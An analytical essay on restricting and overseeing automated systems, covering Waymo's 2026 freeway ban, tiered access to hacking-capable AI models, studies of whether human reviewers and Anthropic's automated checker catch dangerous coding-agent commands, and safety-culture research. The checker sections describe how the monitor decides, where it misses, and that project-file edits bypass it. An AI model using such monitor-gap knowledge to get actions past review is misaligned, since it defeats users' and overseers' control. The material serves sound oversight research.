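On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public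 safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's complaint that the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo correctly pointed out that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But a car that drives at speed through a closure where people are working has come close to killing someone, and a good safety culture would treat that as a near miss.

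### How much evidence a reopening needs

The summer reopening was the most consequential of these decisions. It looks premature in hindsight, but that alone does not make it unreasonable. Waymo had found causes, written software to address them and updated the fleet. But it needed to know how often the new software would still enter a closure, which is hard to establish quickly.

The cars must encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any before engineers can be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 1,000, according to the rule of thumb for failure-free tests. Simulations and closed tracks can provide many of these encounters, but only with arrangements of cones, signs and lorries that the testers thought to include. Driving on open freeway adds little evidence, since most miles contain no closure.

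Cars that share software also share its mistakes. Waymo's filing and the DMV describe 16 entries into construction zones between April and November, which all fell on four days, with one, five, seven and three entries respectively. If seven cars misread the same cones, that is closer to one failure than to seven. A fleet can also quickly collect many successes from a small number of situations. A hundred cars passing the same closure correctly are weak evidence that they will handle the next one correctly.

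Waymo could have reopened more slowly, such as by keeping a specialist behind the wheel until the cars had encountered enough closures. It has continued testing this way since November. Before passengers can return in California, the DMV requires evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. The condition is sensible because it depends on performance rather than a date, though the public statements do not specify how many closures would be enough.

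### When every car reaches its limit at once

The DMV's order became public on 17 November. The next morning, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from a manhole. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

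The car on Oak Street did better than in April in one way, because it stopped before the water. But it stopped in a place that made the flooding more dangerous for everyone else, much like a shuttle that stops on a level crossing.

The passenger's trouble with support suggests another weakness. Remote staff can cover a large fleet because cars normally need them at different times. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help once a day, on average between one and two of them need it at any moment. If a storm makes each car need help ten times in 90 minutes, the average rises to about 222. A company that staffs for the ordinary day will have nobody free when the whole fleet reaches the edge of its domain together, and its cars will wait in the road. It is unclear whether this happened to the passenger, who was only guessing that too many people were calling.

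Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm and cut the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It acted earlier for the next storms. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped all rides from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides.

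The table sorts the year's failures by what went wrong.

| Date | What happened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix passed closure signs | Specification and detection: the domain did not exclude planned closures, and the cars missed the signs |
| 20 April | A car drove into floodwater it had detected | Response: it slowed but did not stop |
| 18 May | Seven Bay Area cars drove between cones | Detection, or a wrong priority in the software |
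| 20 May | A car got stuck in Atlanta | Detection: the flood came before the alerts |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame | Decision to reopen: the June remedy was not sufficient |
| 18 November | Cars stalled on flooded San Francisco streets | Safe state: they stopped where they blocked traffic |

These labels are judgements, and several rows could have two. For example, Waymo restricted freeway driving in April but was driving on Bay Area freeways on 18 May. That incident may also involve a premature reopening, or the April restriction may have covered only some freeways.

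The finer restrictions kept failing, but the crudest one, taking every car off the road before the storm, had little chance of failing. This supports wide safety margins wherever a system is bad at detecting the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The drawback is that passengers have to travel some other way.

### Crash rates inside the domain

The size of that drawback depends on how safe the cars normally are. The evidence from city streets is good. Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

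| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The figures for Waymo come from crash reports that every operator must file with NHTSA, and they count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways, give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjust the human any-injury rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

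The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A count of three could occur by chance even if the true average were as high as nine, which would still be roughly 85% below the human rate. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They read descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They had to do this because operators must report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. They judged that only 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, serious enough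 to report to the police.

By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. The study is more independent than Waymo's own, but it still relies on the company for mileage data.

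Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which complicates comparisons of how severe their crashes are. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied reports from all operators of automated vehicles and found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. In the crashes Jang compared with human ones, 28% of the automated ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only automated vehicles with someone inside raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. This adjustment does not affect comparisons of how often crashes happen. Waymo replies, fairly convincingly, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

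The DMV can't use these results to decide whether to let Waymo back onto freeways, because both studies exclude freeway driving. They also count only crashes, so a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't raise the rate. Waymo's own comparison even leaves out crashes caused by a stalled Waymo if the Waymo itself isn't hit.

Restriction also makes Waymo look safer in the comparison, because the human average includes driving in storms that keep Waymo's cars in their depots. The effect is probably small, since storms severe enough to stop the service are rare in these cities. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who spoke to Sataua, raises a different problem, which is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

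"Imminent hazard" and "95% fewer serious crashes" can therefore both be accurate, because the first describes freeway closures and the second describes city streets, where the cars have driven for years. This supports the central claim for restriction, that safety depends on where a system operates. But restricting too much can also cause harm. Waymo's figures imply that a pause on ordinary streets would lead to about three more crashes with injuries for every million miles it shifted to average human drivers.

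### Restricting a model by user

Developers can limit a self-driving car to certain streets and weather. With a general-purpose model, they can instead limit what it will do or who can ask it to. The most prominent restrictions of 2026 did both, mainly because of hacking.

Governments imposed some of these restrictions. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month described the government's access to new models before release as voluntary, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. As with Waymo's return to freeways, the 19-day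 withdrawal reduced risk after 1 July only if something had changed in the meantime, such as the models' safeguards or what the government knew about them.

OpenAI also restricted its Astra model, releasing it but limiting access to its strongest cyber abilities, as Fried reported. The company had itself rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, that level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

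OpenAI and Anthropic now sort users into tiers. The public gets models that should refuse dangerous hacking requests, while approved users get fewer refusals or a separate model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's Mythos. This approach has the same weak points as restricting a robotaxi to certain roads and conditions. Somebody has to specify which requests are too dangerous for the public, and the developer has to detect those requests however users phrase them and decide when to give a wider group access. Unlike road conditions, attackers will deliberately disguise themselves and their requests.

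### Vetting users

Identity is the simplest thing to check. A developer can ask an applicant for an official document, or for proof that they work at a known security company. It can also ask what the work is for and whether the owner of the system to be tested has agreed. These checks can't establish what the user will do after approval, so the developer also needs to log their use and be able to withdraw access.

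Suppose 20,000 people apply for a restricted model and 20 of them intend harm. The vetting is good, rejecting 90% of the attackers and only 10% of the honest applicants. It keeps out 18 attackers and admits two, but it also turns away 1,998 honest people, or 111 for every attacker kept out. The developer might accept that ratio if one successful attack would shut down a hospital, though the honest applicants who lose access may include people who protect hospitals from such attacks.

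Better vetting also doesn't prevent the theft of approved accounts. If thieves take over one in 1,000 of the nearly 18,000 accounts in a year, they will have about 18 stolen accounts, nine times the number of attackers who passed the check. Past a certain point, the developer gains more from protecting accounts and watching how people use them than from asking applicants for more documents.

Misuse of an approved account is harder to detect than a robotaxi's failures. Waymo's record is public partly because operators have to report crashes and partly because a car in a construction zone is easy to film. An attacker has reason to hide the misuse, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. The absence of known misuse is therefore much weaker evidence that a user restriction works than a low crash rate is for a robotaxi's operating limits.

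### Defensive work that needs attacking skills

The most basic objection to these tiers is that finding a flaw and exploiting it take largely the same skill. For example, a volunteer who maintains a program that unpacks compressed files might get a report that a damaged file makes it crash. The crash may be a nuisance, or it may let an attacker take over the computer. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit that takes it over, which a model that refuses to write exploits won't help with. Such a model also blocks penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, because a request from an authorized tester can look identical to one from an attacker.

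Developers can separate some defensive work from attacks. For example, a model could examine code that a user uploads but refuse to attack a live address on the internet. That would help the volunteer and stop some careless misuse, but a competent attacker could still upload the same public code, find the flaw and carry out the last step without the model. Restricting dangerous requests therefore always takes something from defenders, but open access would not necessarily be better. Giving both sides the same tool may still favour the attacker, who needs only one serious flaw, while the defender has to repair them all.

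Who gets approved also matters. A bank has a security department and lawyers who can complete an application for access. A volunteer programmer has no employer to vouch for her, although the bank may use her program in its own software. She may be worse off if others have access and she does not. If approved companies search her code with a restricted model and send her 50 reports, and each takes two hours to check, she has 100 hours of work. At five hours a week, she would need 20 weeks, during which the flaws remain open and more people know about them. The model's developer could avoid much of this by granting access according to how widely software is used, whoever maintains it, and by requiring companies that report a flaw to offer a repair.

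### What a delay is worth

Other developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to match the abilities of the strongest restricted models within months. People can then use those abilities without passing a check, and they can remove any refusals built into the open model. Critics conclude that restrictions inconvenience honest users for a short time and then stop working.

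Supporters reply that the restriction only has to last long enough for defenders to repair the most serious flaws. This argument has merit because a repaired flaw stays repaired after a comparable open-weight model is released. Its strength depends on how quickly defenders make repairs. Suppose there are 10,000 serious flaws and such a model appears after six months. If approved defenders repair 8% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired about 3,900 by then. If they repair only 2% a month, they will have repaired about 1,100, leaving about 8,900 for attackers to exploit.

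How quickly defenders can repair flaws depends partly on how many of them have access, so the supporters' reply conflicts with strict vetting. A developer that approves only 50 large companies lets in few attackers but may waste most of the delay, while approving every plausible maintainer uses the time better but lets some attackers in early. The number of repairs is also only a rough guide to safety, because a repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then look for computers that still run the old one.

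The case for restricting a model's hacking abilities is strongest for flaws that defenders can repair centrally and quickly, such as those in a large cloud service. It is weaker for old hospital equipment or factory controllers that nobody updates. Six months of restricted access may leave almost all the same flaws in this equipment, and its operators would gain more by using that time to disconnect it from the internet.

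## Do human overseers catch errors?

Operators that cannot or do not want to restrict an AI system further usually ask people to check what it does. Coding agents provide some of the best recent evidence on whether those checks work. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file, and the user could refuse any request.

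### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated checker, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

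| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the checker together would have stopped only six more commands than the checker alone, raising the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the checker missed. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, so the commands the checker missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

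The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the group that reaches 50.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer whose customer database is at stake may well read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results when it announced that the checker would become the default. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the checker on these commands.

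### What users approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back on decisions large enough to be worth reading, although many of those rejections probably concern the software's design rather than its safety.

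Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used the automated checker. Its safety systems had flagged all of the sessions, and the users had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker.

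This comparison involves real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged automated sessions for more trivial reasons, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if the two modes were equally safe.

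### When people decide with an AI's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many different tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

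On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations.

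In one team's experiments, adding a person to an AI sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%. At classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

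These averages are not enough to determine whether oversight is worthwhile. The experiments varied enormously, and most measured overall accuracy, which doesn't account for how serious each error is. There is also no average loss when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But if the pattern by relative skill holds, better models will make oversight harder, because the AI will outperform the human on more tasks.

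Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied a decision with higher stakes, whether to release a defendant before trial. American courts use risk scores to help make this decision. Green and Chen built a similar tool and recruited 554 people online. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or miss a court date. Some participants also saw the tool's prediction. Each prediction earned a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed a court date and 0 otherwise.

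| Who predicted | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People without the tool scored barely better than the 0.75 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The tool's advice improved their predictions, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied it every time. More confident participants tended to do worse.

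People also added their own bias. When the tool's prediction was higher than people's unaided prediction, it raised their estimates 26% more for black defendants than for white ones. Fairness is one of the main reasons for putting a person in charge of such decisions, so this result is a problem for supporters of oversight.

The participants were not judges, however, and they saw only the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and gender. The experiment therefore tests whether people can improve on a calculation from nearly the same data. The case for oversight is stronger when people can get information the tool lacks, as when a judge questions the defendant and hears from a lawyer, or a claims handler learns that a flood destroyed the receipts.

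### Checking answers in an unfamiliar field

By contrast, overseers of general-purpose models often know less than the model does. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position. In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, questioned a language model for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

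The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers, which were 75% accurate. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong, which are the errors an overseer is meant to catch.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. For each of 48 questions, they read an AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming each one may have made the conclusion seem more credible.

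Both groups of freelancers ended up about 73% to 74% accurate, close to the AI's 75%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, but their accuracy varied far more, and two of them were more accurate than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, an organisation that wants an independent check should worry if showing reviewers the AI's answer makes them all about as accurate as the AI.

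The models in these experiments are several generations old, and the participants were not experts. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed the model alone. They concluded that those people probably knew some answers that the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

### Green's objection to oversight laws

Many laws nevertheless treat human oversight as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and finds three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee approve each decision. Others let officials depart from the machine's advice, and a third group calls for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

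Green argues that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, based partly on evidence from policing and the courts. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a tool's advice to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. Explanations of a tool's advice can also increase people's trust in it when it is wrong.

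In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. A score can improve sentences only by influencing them, and judges then need to know when it is wrong.

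Green argues that policies requiring human oversight shift the blame for a faulty tool's errors from the managers who chose it to the staff who use it. In his view, an agency that expects frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it. Before adopting any tool for important decisions, an agency should have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

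The demand for evidence is reasonable, and supporters of restriction apply the same rule to driverless cars. But the claim about human ability is too sweeping. Green acknowledges a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors. This study and the bird photographs suggest that overseers can catch errors when they have the right knowledge, and that an organisation should check whether its own overseers do.

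### Why overseers miss errors

Automation bias explains part of the failure. It leads people to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. Studies that Green cites found that the bias persists after training and after instructions to verify the system's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but people can be aware of the bias and still be affected by it.

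Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of a coding agent's changes a day and one change in 1,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful change about once every 20 working days. If she also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless changes, she will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful change she sees. She will learn that stopping the agent usually wastes time, and approving changes without reading them will seem to work just as well for weeks.

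Time pressure adds to this. Anthropic says developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the prompts, often in the middle of other work. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 100 minutes, which is a lot for somebody who uses the agent to save time. Interrupting users this often can lead them to bypass the check. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

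Some prompts also omit information reviewers need. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. One command reads a settings file, which is harmless on most computers but exposes passwords for online services if the developer keeps them there. The players missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they expected threats, though the commands were different too. If expecting threats made the difference, the testers' main problem was inattention rather than ignorance.

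Overseers in some workplaces also lack the authority to intervene, one of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight. This lack of authority cannot explain Anthropic's results, however, because every tester could have refused the command with one click.

### How defenders would redesign oversight

Defenders of human oversight can reply that approving hundreds of small commands is a badly designed task, so its failure is weak evidence against better forms of oversight. They would start by giving people fewer, larger decisions, such as reviewing whole plans instead of single commands. A developer who spends ten minutes on each of five plans is likely to notice more than one who glances at 200 commands. But a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command that wasn't in it, so some later checks are still needed.

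A second proposal is to plant test errors among the real work, as Anthropic's vendor did. Suppose a company adds 100 harmless fakes to 10,000 changes a month, ten of which are harmful. Reviewers would then see a real or planted error in about one of every 92 changes, instead of one in 1,000, and would have more reason to stay alert. The company could also estimate what share of errors they catch. If they catch 60 of the 100 fakes, their true catch rate for similar errors is probably between 50% and 70%. Without fakes, the company mostly learns of the errors that reviewers catch or that later cause visible damage. The method works only if the fakes resemble real errors and reviewers cannot tell them apart.

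Rotating reviewers should help with fatigue, but it could at best keep them performing as they do in their first few minutes, so it is worth little unless they perform well at the start. In Anthropic's results, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The order in which reviewers see information also matters. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a later paper by Green and Chen, compared several ways of presenting a risk score to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applications. People did best when they made their own prediction first, then saw the score and could revise. But under every arrangement, including those with explanations or immediate feedback, participants judged the tool's accuracy poorly and didn't rely on it more when it was more accurate. Deciding first also takes longer, which brings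 back the problem of time.

Real power to stop a system is useful only to reviewers who have information the system lacks. Otherwise their interventions may do more harm than good, as the judges' did. The defenders' case is therefore strongest when someone who knows the circumstances slowly reviews a small number of important decisions. None of these studies tested this full arrangement, and it would leave thousands of routine actions to be checked some other way.

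### Automated review in place of a person

According to Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, an automated checker reviews actions "instead of you", and this has become the normal starting mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that decides whether to block an agent's actions. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project's own folder, go ahead without review. For most other actions, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. In tests from March 2026, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The shares of missed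 actions come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate after the second pass could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The checker missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits to project files bypass it. Anthropic has since strengthened the checker, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a later round of deliberately hostile tests by Apollo Research.

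The 89% therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the checker may do far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Nobody has published a comparable figure for people in the ambiguous scenarios. But the user knows better than any model whether they meant to permit an action, so this is a good question to ask them.

If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user, or the session ends if no user is present. This catches an agent that keeps trying forbidden things, but not an action that the checker wrongly allows. A wrong approval does not count as a block, so the user never sees it.

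Whether this arrangement counts as human oversight depends on what people still do. The definition from Gaube and colleagues allows technology to support human overseers but not to replace them, so the checker's own approvals do not count, even though people wrote its rules. A team that reads the checker's logs, tests it with planted commands and can switch it off is overseeing it, at the level of patterns rather than single actions, but a user who gets no messages from the checker and assumes all is well is not.

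Automated review also brings new risks. A flaw in the checker affects everyone who uses it, whereas a tired developer endangers only one project. An attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly. The agent and the checker may miss the same errors if they come from the same developer. People who rarely review anything may also be out of practice when a difficult case reaches them.

A better checker may also encourage companies to let agents do more. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that got through fell nearly eightfold, from 86.4% when people reviewed them to 11% when the checker did. If a company then let its agents work unattended on eight times as many equally risky tasks, the expected harm would return to about its original level. The company couldn't then claim to have become safer, though the extra work may justify the risk.

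Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its own experiment shows why a quick glance at one more prompt will not be enough. In his post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the checker is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence, particularly on attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as instructions to install a malicious software package. For now, he plans to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage if a human or automated reviewer fails.

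## Does safety culture reduce accidents, and can outsiders judge it?

People who would start by changing the organisation say that decisions to cut an agent's access, plant test errors for reviewers or postpone a launch depend on its safety culture. If they are right, organisations with a better culture should have fewer accidents. AI companies have published far too little to test this, but in other industries researchers have compared staff surveys with injury counts for decades.

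### Safety surveys and injuries

Most of these researchers measure safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. Beus, Payne and colleagues pooled many such studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010). In 11 of them, researchers surveyed groups of workers first and counted injuries afterwards. Groups with a better climate tended to have fewer injuries. The average correlation was −0.24, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one.

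The link is modest. Safety climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups (the correlation of 0.24, squared). A group with an above-average climate has roughly a 58% chance of a below-average injury count, compared with 50% if climate were unrelated to injuries. The link also varied a lot between workplaces, and in some it may have been zero or reversed.

Employees' perception of how committed managers were to safety was the most dependable predictor of injuries in the surveys. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and it was the only aspect of safety climate that Beus and colleagues could expect to be linked to injuries in nearly every workplace. This fits the IAEA's view that managers provide the framework and staff respond to it.

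Two other meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found that employees' safety knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to how safely they worked, followed closely by safety climate. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) compared industries and found that a supportive environment explained the most variation in all of them.

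These findings are weak evidence about disasters, so they offer little reassurance to a developer who fears one catastrophic failure. Only two small studies in the survey-first group excluded minor injuries, and together they found a correlation of just −0.08. The rest included slips, trips and other mishaps that happen often enough to count. The correlation also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a good survey result probably goes out of date.

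### When accidents change attitudes

The correlation may also arise because accidents change attitudes. Suppose a shelf happens to collapse in one of two identical warehouses and breaks a worker's arm. If a researcher surveys both a month later, staff in the unlucky warehouse will probably rate their managers lower. That warehouse will then have both lower survey scores and more injuries, even though its culture did not cause the accident.

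Beus and colleagues looked for this effect by separating studies by whether injuries or the survey came first. In the ten studies that counted a group's injuries before the survey, the correlation was −0.29, slightly stronger than the −0.24 in studies where the survey came first. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite, with −0.22 when injuries came first and −0.33 when the survey did, but it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. It is therefore unsettled which effect is larger, but both probably exist.

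Many studies cannot show whether a poor safety culture causes injuries or injuries lead workers to rate the culture poorly. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries* covers 1,203 workers on 22 Ethiopian building sites. Workers who reported a poor safety climate had about 1.5 times the odds of having been injured in the previous year, but their injuries may have convinced them that management was careless. Surveying workers before counting injuries helps, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Old machinery, for example, could injure workers year after year and also lead them to rate safety poorly.

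Injury counts are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A workplace with a poor safety culture can therefore record few injuries. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* includes an American study of 37 nursing units. Units with a stronger overall safety culture had fewer pressure injuries (a correlation of −0.34), but units with more management support reported more patient falls (+0.35). This is most likely because nurses who trust their managers report more falls, although managers may also give extra support to units where patients often fall.

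### Attempts to change a culture

A better test is to change the culture and see what happens to accidents. One team tried this in ten American hospital systems through a programme called Leadership Saves Lives. For two years, groups of clinicians, managers and others worked on how staff learn from problems, how senior managers support them and how safe people feel speaking up. According to *Organizational culture change in U.S. hospitals*, the team's earlier research had found several of these strengths in the hospitals where the fewest heart-attack patients died.

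The team later summarised the results in *Mitigating structural racism to reduce inequities in sepsis outcomes*. In the six hospitals whose culture shifted substantially, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill they were, fell by 1.07 percentage points. In the other four it fell by 0.23 points. The difference is about eight deaths per 1,000 patients, which is a large benefit if the culture change caused it. But all ten hospitals took part in the programme, so the team could only compare those where it changed the culture with those where it did not. Hospitals that were already improving for other reasons may have found it easier to change.

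Other hospital programmes have done less well:

- Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017), in *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, ran a randomised trial on 33 British wards. Giving staff patients' feedback about safety had no significant effect.
- An evaluation of the UK's Safer Patients Initiative compared four hospitals in the programme with 18 others. As *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* recounts, only one of 11 changes in survey measures favoured the programme.
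- *Implementation of the Comprehensive Unit-Based Safety Program to Improve Infection Prevention* describes a programme in four Indian intensive care units for newborns. Staff washed their hands more reliably and rated management's support for safety 7.6% higher, but neither bloodstream infections nor deaths changed significantly.

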